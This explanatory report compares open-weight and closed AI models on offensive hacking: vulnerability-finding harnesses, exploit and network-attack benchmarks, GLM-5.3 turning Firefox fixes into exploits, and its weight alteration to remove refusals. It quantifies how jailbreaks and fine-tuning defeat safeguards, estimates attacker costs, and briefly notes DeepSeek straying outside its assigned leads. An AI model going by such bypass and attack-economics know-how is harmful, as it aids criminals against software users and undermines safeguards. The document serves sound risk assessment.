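Niels Provos, the security engineer who added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, built an open-source harness called IronCurtain that found flaws nobody had reported. He describes it on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. One agent directs the investigation from a written journal without reading the code, and sends other agents to form hypotheses and test them by running parts of the program. With GLM 5.1, an earlier relative of GLM-5.3, the harness found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library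 and built a test that confirmed it. Provos hasn't named the library because its developers were still working on a repair, so outsiders can't check the claim yet.

Runs with GLM 5.1 cost about as much as runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were $30 each, while an Opus run cost $150. The GLM 5.1 runs averaged 27 million tokens, compared with roughly 10 million for Anthropic's models. Provos also switched to Opus 4.7 to judge how serious the flaw was, because he considered it the stronger model for deep analysis. He later reported that IronCurtain had reproduced the OpenBSD flaw with GLM 5.1 as well, though by then he already knew what the flaw was.

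### Model, harness and expert

Several of these studies tested the same models, so comparing them partly separates the effect of the harness from that of the model. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc Security's. GPT-5.4 ranked the FreeBSD flaw first in two of Semgrep's eight runs, and found it in every run inside both nano-analyzer and Vidoc Security's harness. The studies used different prompts and scoring rules, but the harness probably explains most of such wide gaps. The model also matters, since GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in the same harness in which Opus 4.6 found it.

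In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo gave five open-weight models and Opus 4.7 four versions of one well-known flaw, two of them compiled into machine code. The open-weight models did worse on the harder versions, but a good harness closed most of the gap, and GLM-5.1 matched Opus 4.7 throughout.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tests how well models find one type of web flaw, in which an application lets one user open another's records. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many of the 144 real flaws with the best of three harnesses as with the worst. Plain models with a standard prompt found between 6.7% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and 38.2% (Claude Opus 5) of the flaws, a 5.7-fold range. Semgrep, which sells a harness, says the harness matters more than the model, but on these figures the two matter about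 equally. GLM-5.2 found 16.0% of the flaws and Mythos Preview 13.9%, and about four in five of each model's reports were correct. That is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 is better, because Mythos Preview was available only inside an Anthropic product that searches for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep graded it by a different method.

The experts' contribution is harder to measure, because they did their work before and after the runs. Fort wrote prompts that describe common kinds of memory error, and had to sort through the results. Provos improved his harness after steering it by hand through the OpenBSD flaw, and later runs needed no steering. Once that knowledge is in published software, an attacker can download it along with the weights. Nano-analyzer, IronCurtain and clearbluejar's filter are all free. If AISLE is right that the system matters more than the model, keeping a frontier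 model off the market protects less than Anthropic hoped, and publishing a harness helps make cheap models dangerous.

Cheap models can recognise many flaws in a function or file that a harness gives them, and reading every file costs so little that an attacker hardly needs to choose files carefully. Models that run on a home computer can do this privately, without the rented hardware that GLM-5.3 requires. They are much less reliable at rejecting false alarms. Confirming a flaw by running the program has worked with GLM 5.1, but a smaller Qwen model that Provos tried could not run his workflow at all.

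This weakness affects attackers and defenders differently. A maintainer has to read every report, and Fort blames a flood of false ones for the end of curl's bug bounty programme. An attacker can stop after finding one real flaw, and may not mind missing the rest.

None of these studies measured false alarms over a large codebase whose flaws were all known, and none gave the tools to a novice. Nearly all of them used software with public source code, but the source code of a hospital's billing system, for example, usually isn't public. None had a cheap model turn a flaw it had found into a working attack. Fort asked his models only to describe a possible attack and never ran what they proposed.

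## Tests of building exploits and attacking networks

To use a software flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in V8, the engine that Google's Chrome browser uses to run the programs inside web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The 41 flaws it uses all date from after 2023. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the benchmark grades progress across 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to a full exploit, which makes the target run any code the attacker likes.

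A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month later, 32%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% in its own assessment, so the way a test is run can account for about three points of difference. Kimi K3's lead is larger than that, but the model produced no full exploits in 41 tries. The leading closed models, which the testers ran with safeguards switched off, produced an average of 20 in 41. An attacker can't use a partial exploit without an expert to finish it, so the number of full exploits is a better measure of the potential for misuse than the score.

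Kimi K3 may still be able to write a full exploit, despite failing all 41 attempts. By the rule of three, its average success rate could be as high as 3/41, or about 7%. The closed models succeeded 49% of the time. Even at 7%, each of Kimi K3's attempts would have to cost less than a seventh as much as theirs for it to produce exploits more cheaply. The 7% is also an average over 41 different flaws, each tried once, so Kimi K3 could have had an even chance of exploiting one of them and still failed.

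### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Less than a month after Kimi K3 came out, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. For the new version, Z.ai kept the same base model and extended the later stage of training, with more practice tasks, more varied environments and more computing power. This supports the view that GLM-5.3's skill at exploits came largely from Z.ai's own training. An open-weight developer can also improve that skill a lot in two months, so the lag measured for one model may be a poor guide to the lag for the next.

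On another test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 completed 29 tasks with a two-hour budget and 39 with a six-hour one, according to its developer, Z.ai. GLM-5.3 completed 105 and 130. Tripling the time gave the older model about a third more tasks, while switching to the newer model more than tripled the number. An attacker using GLM-5.2 would therefore have remained far behind even with longer runs. Z.ai adjusted the budgets for each model's speed, so they aren't actual elapsed hours.

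Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview also comes from ExploitBench. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 built 50 full exploits (12%) and Mythos Preview built 56 (14%). Two equally good models would often differ by that much by chance, but the data are also consistent with Mythos Preview being up to six percentage points better, which would be a large advantage at rates this low.

The results for the three open-weight models can't all be compared directly. UK AISI and CAISI counted 41 samples per model in their joint assessment, while Anthropic counted 410 attempts, presumably ten at each flaw. The closed models in the joint assessment succeeded 49% of the time, but Mythos Preview succeeded only 14% of the time in Anthropic's run. Yet Mythos Preview scored well above both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in CAISI's ExploitBench runs, according to a social-media post reproduced in Mediafax's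 *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Some of the difference between 49% and 14% may come from newer closed models, but much of it probably comes from test conditions, such as the harness and the number of tokens allowed. GLM-5.3's 12% is far below the joint assessment's 49% but close to Mythos Preview's 14%, and the comparison with Mythos Preview is fairer because one tester ran both models.

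The total of 50 also doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 succeeded every time on five flaws or only once or twice on most of the flaws. Paying for more runs would help an attacker only in the second case.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may gain from making GLM-5.3 look dangerous, but it also sells an expensive model, so it has little commercial reason to report that a cheap one nearly equals it. Independent testers have partly confirmed the finding. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It estimated that the model was about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry estimated a longer lag.

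ExploitBench is public, so memorisation or tuning may have raised some of these scores. Anthropic's private benchmark is less exposed to this problem. On 100 randomly chosen tasks from it, GLM-5.3 achieved full control of the program in 4, according to Kumari, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 achieved it in none. This difference is small, and if GLM-5.3 and either of the others were equally good, GLM-5.3 would still get all four successes about one time in sixteen. At a 4% success rate, an attacker would need 25 attempts per success on average.

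### Attacking a simulated network

The models rank in the same order on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, and the two most capable did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

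An attacker using Kimi K3 would need nine attempts to have the same chance of at least one success as a single attempt with a closed model that succeeds 60% of the time. On average, one success takes ten runs of Kimi K3 or 1.7 runs of the closed model, so Kimi K3 is cheaper per success only if its runs cost less than a sixth as much. AISI estimated that a full-length run with Opus 4.6 costs $85. If runs of the leading closed models cost about that much, a Kimi K3 run would have to cost less than $14.

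The table pairs Kimi K3's completion rate with AISI's estimated prices for two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last column adds $100 to every run, an invented figure for the trouble an attacker might face on a real network, such as losing a rented server or a stolen password.

| | Cost of a run | Completion rate | Cost per completed attack | With $100 of trouble per run |
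|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model at Opus 4.6's price | $85 | 6 in 10 | $142 | $308 |
| Open model at GLM-5.2's price | $46 | 1 in 10 | $460 | $1,460 |
| Open model at V4-Pro's price | $1.19 | 1 in 10 | $12 | $1,012 |

At GLM-5.2's price, the open model is more expensive even when failure costs nothing. At V4-Pro's price, it is far cheaper unless each run carries a risk worth more than about $16. These amounts are very uncertain because ten runs is a tiny sample. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so the average number of runs per success could be as low as a little over two or as high as 400. The average step reached is better evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker, because every run contributes to it, not only the ones that finish.

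The testing company Irregular found a similar gap in its own simulations. According to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, no publicly evaluated model could complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began to complete some early in 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to do so. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never a whole scenario. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to knowledge of hacking than to reliability, because the best closed models are better at keeping a long operation coherent and recovering from setbacks. If so, a better harness might close some of the gap, because software can keep records and check results for the model.

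GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times adds that this counts scenarios GLM-5.3 completed at least once, so the result doesn't show how often it would succeed. GPT-6 Astra scored 9 out of 10 in a separate assessment whose tests were not identical, so it is probably ahead of GLM-5.3, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Irregular also gave Kimi K3 open-ended research on real software, where it made progress but produced no working result that Irregular could verify.

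### The Vals study and its prices

In November 2026 the testing company Vals AI reported a much smaller gap. It built two simulated company networks. In one, models had to break in through a public website, and in the harder one, they had to break into one company to reach another. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to approved partners, reached about 81% of the goals, and an open-weight DeepSeek model reached 73%, according to a Mediafax article based on a Wired report.

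On the harder network, the OpenAI model reached 27 of 31 goals (87%) and DeepSeek reached 21 (68%). The Russian site The Geek describes OpenAI's 81% and DeepSeek's 73% as averages over the two tests. If they are plain averages, DeepSeek must have done slightly better on the easier network, by about 78% to 75%. That fits AISI's tests, in which open-weight models come closest on short tasks and fall behind on long ones. It also means the average understates the gap for an attacker who needs to get through a supplier to reach the real target.

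Both accounts put the cost of an attempt at $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with "GPT-6 Sol". The restricted Daybreak version, which achieved the 81%, may cost the same, but neither account says so. If the prices are right, one attempt with GPT-6 Sol costs as much as about six to 23 attempts with DeepSeek. The formula can't turn these prices into a cost per success, because the 73% is a share of goals, and an attacker who needs the last goal may gain nothing from reaching the first 21.

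The comparison also overstates the advantage most criminals would get from closed models, because they can't get the Daybreak model. They have to choose between DeepSeek and a closed model that may refuse their requests or report them. Vals AI tested only two networks and didn't attack real companies. Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, thinks open-weight models can already contribute to advanced attacks, but warns that American laboratories may have stronger systems they haven't released. OpenAI announced another restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November.

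### Small, cheap models on narrower targets

Cheap models look best where each target is small and the harness can check whether an attack worked. The Israeli company A Security generated web applications with 14 planted flaws each and gave every model the same 100 leads to follow up. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash exploited 93% of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 exploited 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did no better than GLM-5.3. The applications were new, so no model could have memorised them, and had some realistic protections, such as limits on how quickly a visitor could send requests.

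A Security reported the cost per confirmed finding, a direct measure of c/p. It was $0.81 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $10.49 for GLM-5.3 and between $9.54 and $31.85 for the closed models. GLM-5.3 therefore cost more per confirmed finding than the cheapest closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The costs don't include finding the leads, using a browser or coordinating the agents. If those added $5 to every finding, Gemini would cost two and a half times as much per finding as DeepSeek, down from twelve times. The closed models tested also weren't the best available in November, and A Security sells the hacking system the models ran in.

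Of the two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 found fewer flaws per run than DeepSeek, but it was the only model tested that found every flaw at least once in three runs. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned lead more often than any other model, in at least 4.5% of cases. That is a problem for a security firm whose contract allows it to test only certain systems, but it hardly matters to a criminal.

The security company Enclave reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash broke into all 11 vulnerable targets in the company's benchmark and none of the four repaired ones (Tsarimi, 2026, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*). The accepted runs cost $4.65 in total, or 42 cents per target. Enclave reviewed every command and found that six attacks followed the planned path and five got in by routes the designers hadn't intended. The unplanned routes would be just as useful to an attacker, but if they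 were accidents of how Enclave built its targets, the score overstates how well the model would do on real systems, where those accidents would be different or absent.

One result suggests that an attacker may not always need a data centre. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, has 26 billion weights and can run on a Mac laptop. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* reports that it tied with a version of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.58% on CyberBench, a separate test from the network study. Nine of the 49 entries scored higher. Inkling 2 Mini cost $0.93 per test, compared with $4.17 for Opus. The tie could mean that the small model has caught up, or that CyberBench has too few hard tasks to separate them. Inkling 2 Small, a larger model in the same family, scored only 12.63% on a demanding test of long computer tasks, so the family probably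 wouldn't get far through a 32-step network attack.

### Firefox and the patch gap

Most of these tests used old flaws, planted flaws or simulated networks, but Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on current software. Developers of open-source programs usually publish a fix in the source code before users receive the update. During this period, called the patch gap, the fix can point a careful reader to the flaw. Exploiting the patch gap used to require scarce expertise or access to a restricted model.

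In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 try to turn the security fixes in six Firefox versions, released between 17 September and 26 October, into working exploits. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version was released. It succeeded on all six, each time producing a web page that could read a file on the computer of anyone who opened it, which could expose passwords or let the attacker log in to some services as the victim. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

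Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, before the repairs came out, so the model can't have relied on memory, and this result is better evidence of skill than the ExploitBench scores. But the six successes aren't fully independent. The published repairs weren't enough to get past Firefox's other protections, so the attacks on the most recent versions also needed an unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla repaired it in version 159.0 on 27 October. In later versions, GLM-5.3 might have found another way past the protections, or its attacks might have failed.

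The $1,000 also leaves out the cost of getting started. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic offline test environment. Spread over six versions, that is about $17,000 each. Over a year of weekly updates it would fall to roughly $3,000 each, and someone who got hold of a finished set-up would pay little more than the $1,000. Ament and colleagues say they meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The model's part of the work fits that description, but few such hackers have $100,000 or know how to build the test environment. The experiment is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 can do the job inside a good harness, and weaker evidence that a novice could get it to do so. No company whose service Epoch AI used blocked the work, although the researchers presented it as a security exercise.

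Similar attempts on Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent around $100,000. Ament and colleagues confirm the press accounts of this but warn that it isn't strong evidence of safety, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. If all the money had gone on full attempts at $1,000 each, the rule of three suggests that a hundred failures would still allow a success rate of up to roughly 3%, or one success per $33,000. A state could easily afford that, but it would be a lot for a petty thief. Some of the money probably went on preparation, which would mean fewer attempts and a higher upper limit on the success rate.

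Anthropic's researchers had a cheaper success with Chrome when they gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw, along with another known flaw, and the model combined the two into an exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model work, and cost $20.40. Counting the human's time at $50 an hour, the total is about $37. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because Anthropic's researchers supplied the flaws, while Epoch AI's model had to work out for itself how to break into a current release. Disclosed flaws are therefore cheap to exploit on computers whose owners haven't updated Chrome, even if the same class of model can't break into the newest version.

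In another session with Anthropic's researchers, the full GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files, a result similar to Epoch AI's. Expert guidance may have contributed to the exploit, and Kumari doesn't give the session's cost.

### How a closed model does the same job

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox repairs, from which it built 8 working exploits that could run the attacker's code. This result isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic counted individual repairs, while Epoch AI counted whole releases, in which the model could choose whichever repair was easiest to exploit. If a model succeeds with 44% of repairs and a release contains five, the chance that at least one works is about 95%, provided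 the chances are independent. Epoch AI also asked only for an exploit that reads a file, which gives an attacker less power than running any code.

Having several flaws to choose from helps a weaker model in the same way, because an attacker who will accept any flaw in a release doesn't need a model that can exploit a particular one. Efforts to find and repair more flaws can add to the choice. According to a summary of a paper on Project Glasswing, reproduced by Mediafax, the 13 firms with early access to Mythos Preview each disclosed about 36 more flaws a month than expected from a comparison with Chinese technology firms, an increase of about 120%. Compared with large non-Chinese firms, the increase was about 40%. Attackers can no longer keep a flaw secret once it is disclosed, but they can use the repair to locate it and attack users who haven't yet received the update.

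Keeping source code private gives less protection than it once did. Tested on 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public, Mythos Preview built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. With their safeguards off, Anthropic's public models could also build exploits, but fewer. Ament and colleagues haven't tried this with open-weight models but expect the threat to grow as those models improve. If it does, flaws in a hospital's closed-source billing system will become easier to exploit once its maker releases a patch.

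Software companies can respond by shortening the gap. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, moving them out of test versions faster, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. If a repair becomes public early in the week, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit would still have several days to use it.

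The next open-weight models may not continue the trend. Ament and colleagues cited early benchmark data suggesting that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. But Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot reduced the model's offensive abilities before releasing it, as Tencent did with its Hy4 model. Attackers can still use GLM-5.3.

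### Defenders, choice of target and profit

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network has no active defenders or security software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure there was a route to the final goal. A real network may have no such route, in which case every model fails. Detection probably hurts a cheap model more than an expensive one, because the cheap model needs more attempts. If a company's security team shuts the attacker out after one failure, Kimi K3 can't make the nine attempts it would need to match a model that succeeds 60% of the time.

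An attacker who doesn't care which company they hit can get around this by trying nine companies once each. Their chance of at least one success is still 61%, and each company sees only one intrusion. Because the tests fix the target in advance, they understate what a cheap model can do for this kind of attacker. They are more accurate for an attacker with one particular target. In a real campaign, though, someone has to find suitable victims and get into their networks before either kind of attacker can start from inside. Anthropic similarly notes that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take time and money that its exploit tests don't measure.

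None of these experiments measured whether an attack would be profitable. A Firefox exploit built from a fix that has not yet been released stops working on each computer as soon as the update arrives. An attacker who wanted a new exploit for every weekly release would spend about $1,000 a week on computing, or $52,000 a year. If each visitor to the malicious page were worth $2 in stolen accounts, the attacker would need 500 visitors a week with the right version of Firefox to cover the computing, and would still have to attract them, sort through the stolen data and turn it into money. A spy who wants files from one official's computer does not need to make a profit and could spend the $1,000 once, as long as the official uses Firefox and opens the page before the update arrives.

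## Tests with safeguards removed and models retrained

The exploit and network tests mostly show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The testers usually switched off the closed models' filters, which an attacker can't do. Apart from price, open weights matter because anyone who has them can change the model. They can remove its trained refusals to make its existing skills available, or train it further to add new ones.

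Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable any filter shipped with the weights, and that enough further training can undo any model's own safeguards. Developers of open models can therefore only hope to make safeguards harder to remove. So far removal hasn't been very hard, since people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

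### How often open models refuse

In July 2026, CAISI tested an unmodified GLM-5.2, which refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known ways to get around refusals, and even the most effective one tended to make the answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-building tasks, each up to 300 turns long. CAISI infers that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with hacking when a request isn't openly malicious. Security professionals also build exploits for legitimate reasons, so a model can't easily tell them apart from malicious users.

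The safety non-profit SaferAI got a starker result, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks or dual-use biology tasks, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. This independently supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are stronger, but it also shows that they can block legitimate testers.

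GLM-5.3 also refuses directly malicious requests. Fasano and colleagues give a range of 64% to 100% for getting past its safeguards, which covers three separate results. According to Kumari, two techniques that leave the weights unchanged got the model to engage 64% and 92% of the time, while a copy with altered weights engaged every time. Z.ai delayed the download by two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, Axios reports. The delay may have helped the partners, but the model's refusals were still weak afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

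A model can engage with a request and still fail at it, and GLM-5.3 built full exploits in only 12% of its attempts on ExploitBench. Still, refusals at these rates add little to an attacker's costs. If a refused request has the same chance of being accepted on the next try, a 64% engagement rate raises the cost of each accepted request by a little over half, and a 92% rate raises it by less than a tenth. GLM-5.3's price advantage over Mythos Preview is far larger than either increase.

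### What it costs to remove the safeguards

Anthropic's researchers, who had no experience with the technique, spent about $4,400 on computing to alter GLM-5.3's weights, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost at about $1,200, so the figure is uncertain. Kumari reports that the model's refusal rate fell from above 90% to around 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests, while its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Tom's Hardware reports refusal rates of 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for the lighter GLM-5.3-Flash, perhaps from a different set of requests.

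Even $4,400 would rent eight H200 chips for only about six days at the rate Tom's Hardware used for running GLM-5.3. Only one person has to pay it, because others can then download the altered copy for free. Several developers posted such copies within days of the model's launch. Casper and colleagues warn that when many people modify an open model in turn, any of them can add harmful hidden behaviour. Criminals who download a stranger's copy face that risk too. For most attackers, the larger expense would be the hardware for running the altered copy.

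Attackers using a closed model can't access the weights, so they have to get past the safeguards each time. How hard this is depends on the company. The techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 all failed against safeguarded Claude models, but the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (techniques that work on many different requests) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reports. An attacker who knows one of these may need almost no extra effort today, but has to start again if the company repairs the weakness or bans the account. That might not matter for an afternoon's work, but a gang that wants to run the same operation for a year would have good reason to prefer a model that nobody can change or withdraw, even if it is somewhat weaker. Attackers can also combine a weak unrestricted model with a strong closed one, so an open model can contribute to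 harm without replacing a closed one.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Removing refusals can't give a model skills it never had, but further training might. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much an attacker could add this way. It assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, the ability to collect training data on harmful tasks and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave such assumptions vague, which makes their results hard to interpret. OpenAI stated its assumptions unusually clearly. It also used its own best training methods, which most attackers presumably couldn't match.

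OpenAI first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a general science test. OpenAI then trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking. It compared the results with its closed model o3 and with a danger threshold it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below High in both fields.

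The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Without hints from the testers, every model, including o3, scored zero on simulated networks. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals couldn't help. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. It thinks a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching code offline, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

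Biology went differently. The retrained model improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it could search the web.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
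| Written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

The test with written answers shows why testers need to remove refusals before they judge an open model's capabilities. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. After retraining, it scored above the estimated human expert level of about 20%.

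According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or hacking, and OpenAI published the weights. The claim that gpt-oss fell below o3 is well supported for hacking but less so for biology, where the two models scored about the same in the only tests run with an outside organisation.

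### Why the result doesn't cover later models

The hacking result was reassuring because gpt-oss's main weakness was in carrying out long tasks, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on these, so an attacker with a smaller budget had little chance of fixing the weakness. Later open-weight models are better at long tasks. GLM-5.3 has built working exploits and Kimi K3 has completed a simulated network attack, both without being retrained by an attacker. Further training might make them more dangerous, but Z.ai had already trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, so it may have as little left to gain as gpt-oss did. Anthropic's altered copy doesn't show whether further training would make the models more capable, because the alteration removed refusals and wasn't meant to add skill.

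The comparison with o3 is also no longer useful. It worked because o3 was below High, so a weaker model had to be below High too. Even in August 2025, o3 didn't represent the frontier in biology, because OpenAI had begun treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High less than three weeks earlier. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 in general ability, and GPT-5.2 came out two months before Opus 4.6 and well after o3. General ability is a rough guide to ability in biology, but nobody could now conclude that an open model like GLM-5.2 is below High by assuming that it is weaker than o3.

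OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss added little marginal risk, because on most of the biology tests some open-weight model already scored at or near its level. But the same argument can be made for every new release. If each one scores three points above the last, the difference may be within the margin of error each time, yet after six releases the best open model is 18 points better. OpenAI recognises this problem and advises developers to consider absolute risk as well. It also thinks even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

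OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open models, so the study probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them, and therefore the marginal risk. But OpenAI used fairly small training sets and a simple harness, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than it did. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

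### Knowledge of biology and chemistry

Open-weight models are closer to closed ones in scientific knowledge than in hacking. On the multiple-choice test of practical biology, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, according to Zhang, and the best open and closed models were within five points of the estimate for human experts. The one-point lead in the table is for the retrained gpt-oss. Ten months later, the gap was still small on general science. On GPQA, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2, 93% for Mythos Preview and 95.5% for GPT-5.5, with a standard error of about two points on each. On a harder set of science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, GPT-5.5 79% and Mythos Preview 83%. In the same assessment, Mythos Preview had a far wider lead on ExploitBench.

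The scores are close partly because of the tests. GPQA is nearly saturated, and both sets consist of ordinary science questions, so they are weak evidence of whether a model could help with weapons. SaferAI used more relevant tasks and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web.

If the knowledge gap is that small, refusals may account for most of the difference between open and closed models in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the models answered and how fully, so some of the answers may have been wrong.

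There is less evidence about chemistry. OpenAI's High threshold covers biological and chemical weapons together, but all four of the company's own tests concern biology. GPQA mixes chemistry with other subjects.

Repeated attempts also help less in biology than in hacking. OpenAI had many copies of its retrained model answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, but the scores didn't improve. Laboratory advice is hard to check, so a weaker model can't make up for wrong answers by producing more answers. This matters less if the model knows nearly as much as a closed one. Written tests can't measure whether somebody could act on the advice, and trials of novices in a laboratory come closer.

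### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing refusals is cheap because the hazardous knowledge is still in the model's weights. Developers can try to keep a model from acquiring that knowledge by filtering hazardous documents out of its training data. Casper and colleagues explain that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the main phase of training, from trillions of tokens of text, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. To add the missing knowledge to a filtered model, an attacker would have to find the material and pay to train the model on it, which should cost more than removing refusals.

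The results are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite two projects from 2025 in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. In one of them, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. (Kyle O'Brien, who led that project, is a co-author of the review.)

Filtering made no clear difference with gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology data sets. It compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini, which had similar general ability and whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. Once both had stopped refusing, they did about equally well on biology. OpenAI suggests that an attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the missing text, but it also lists restoring it among the things that could make the model more dangerous than its tests showed. Halving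 the data is a mild form of filtering, since a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain.

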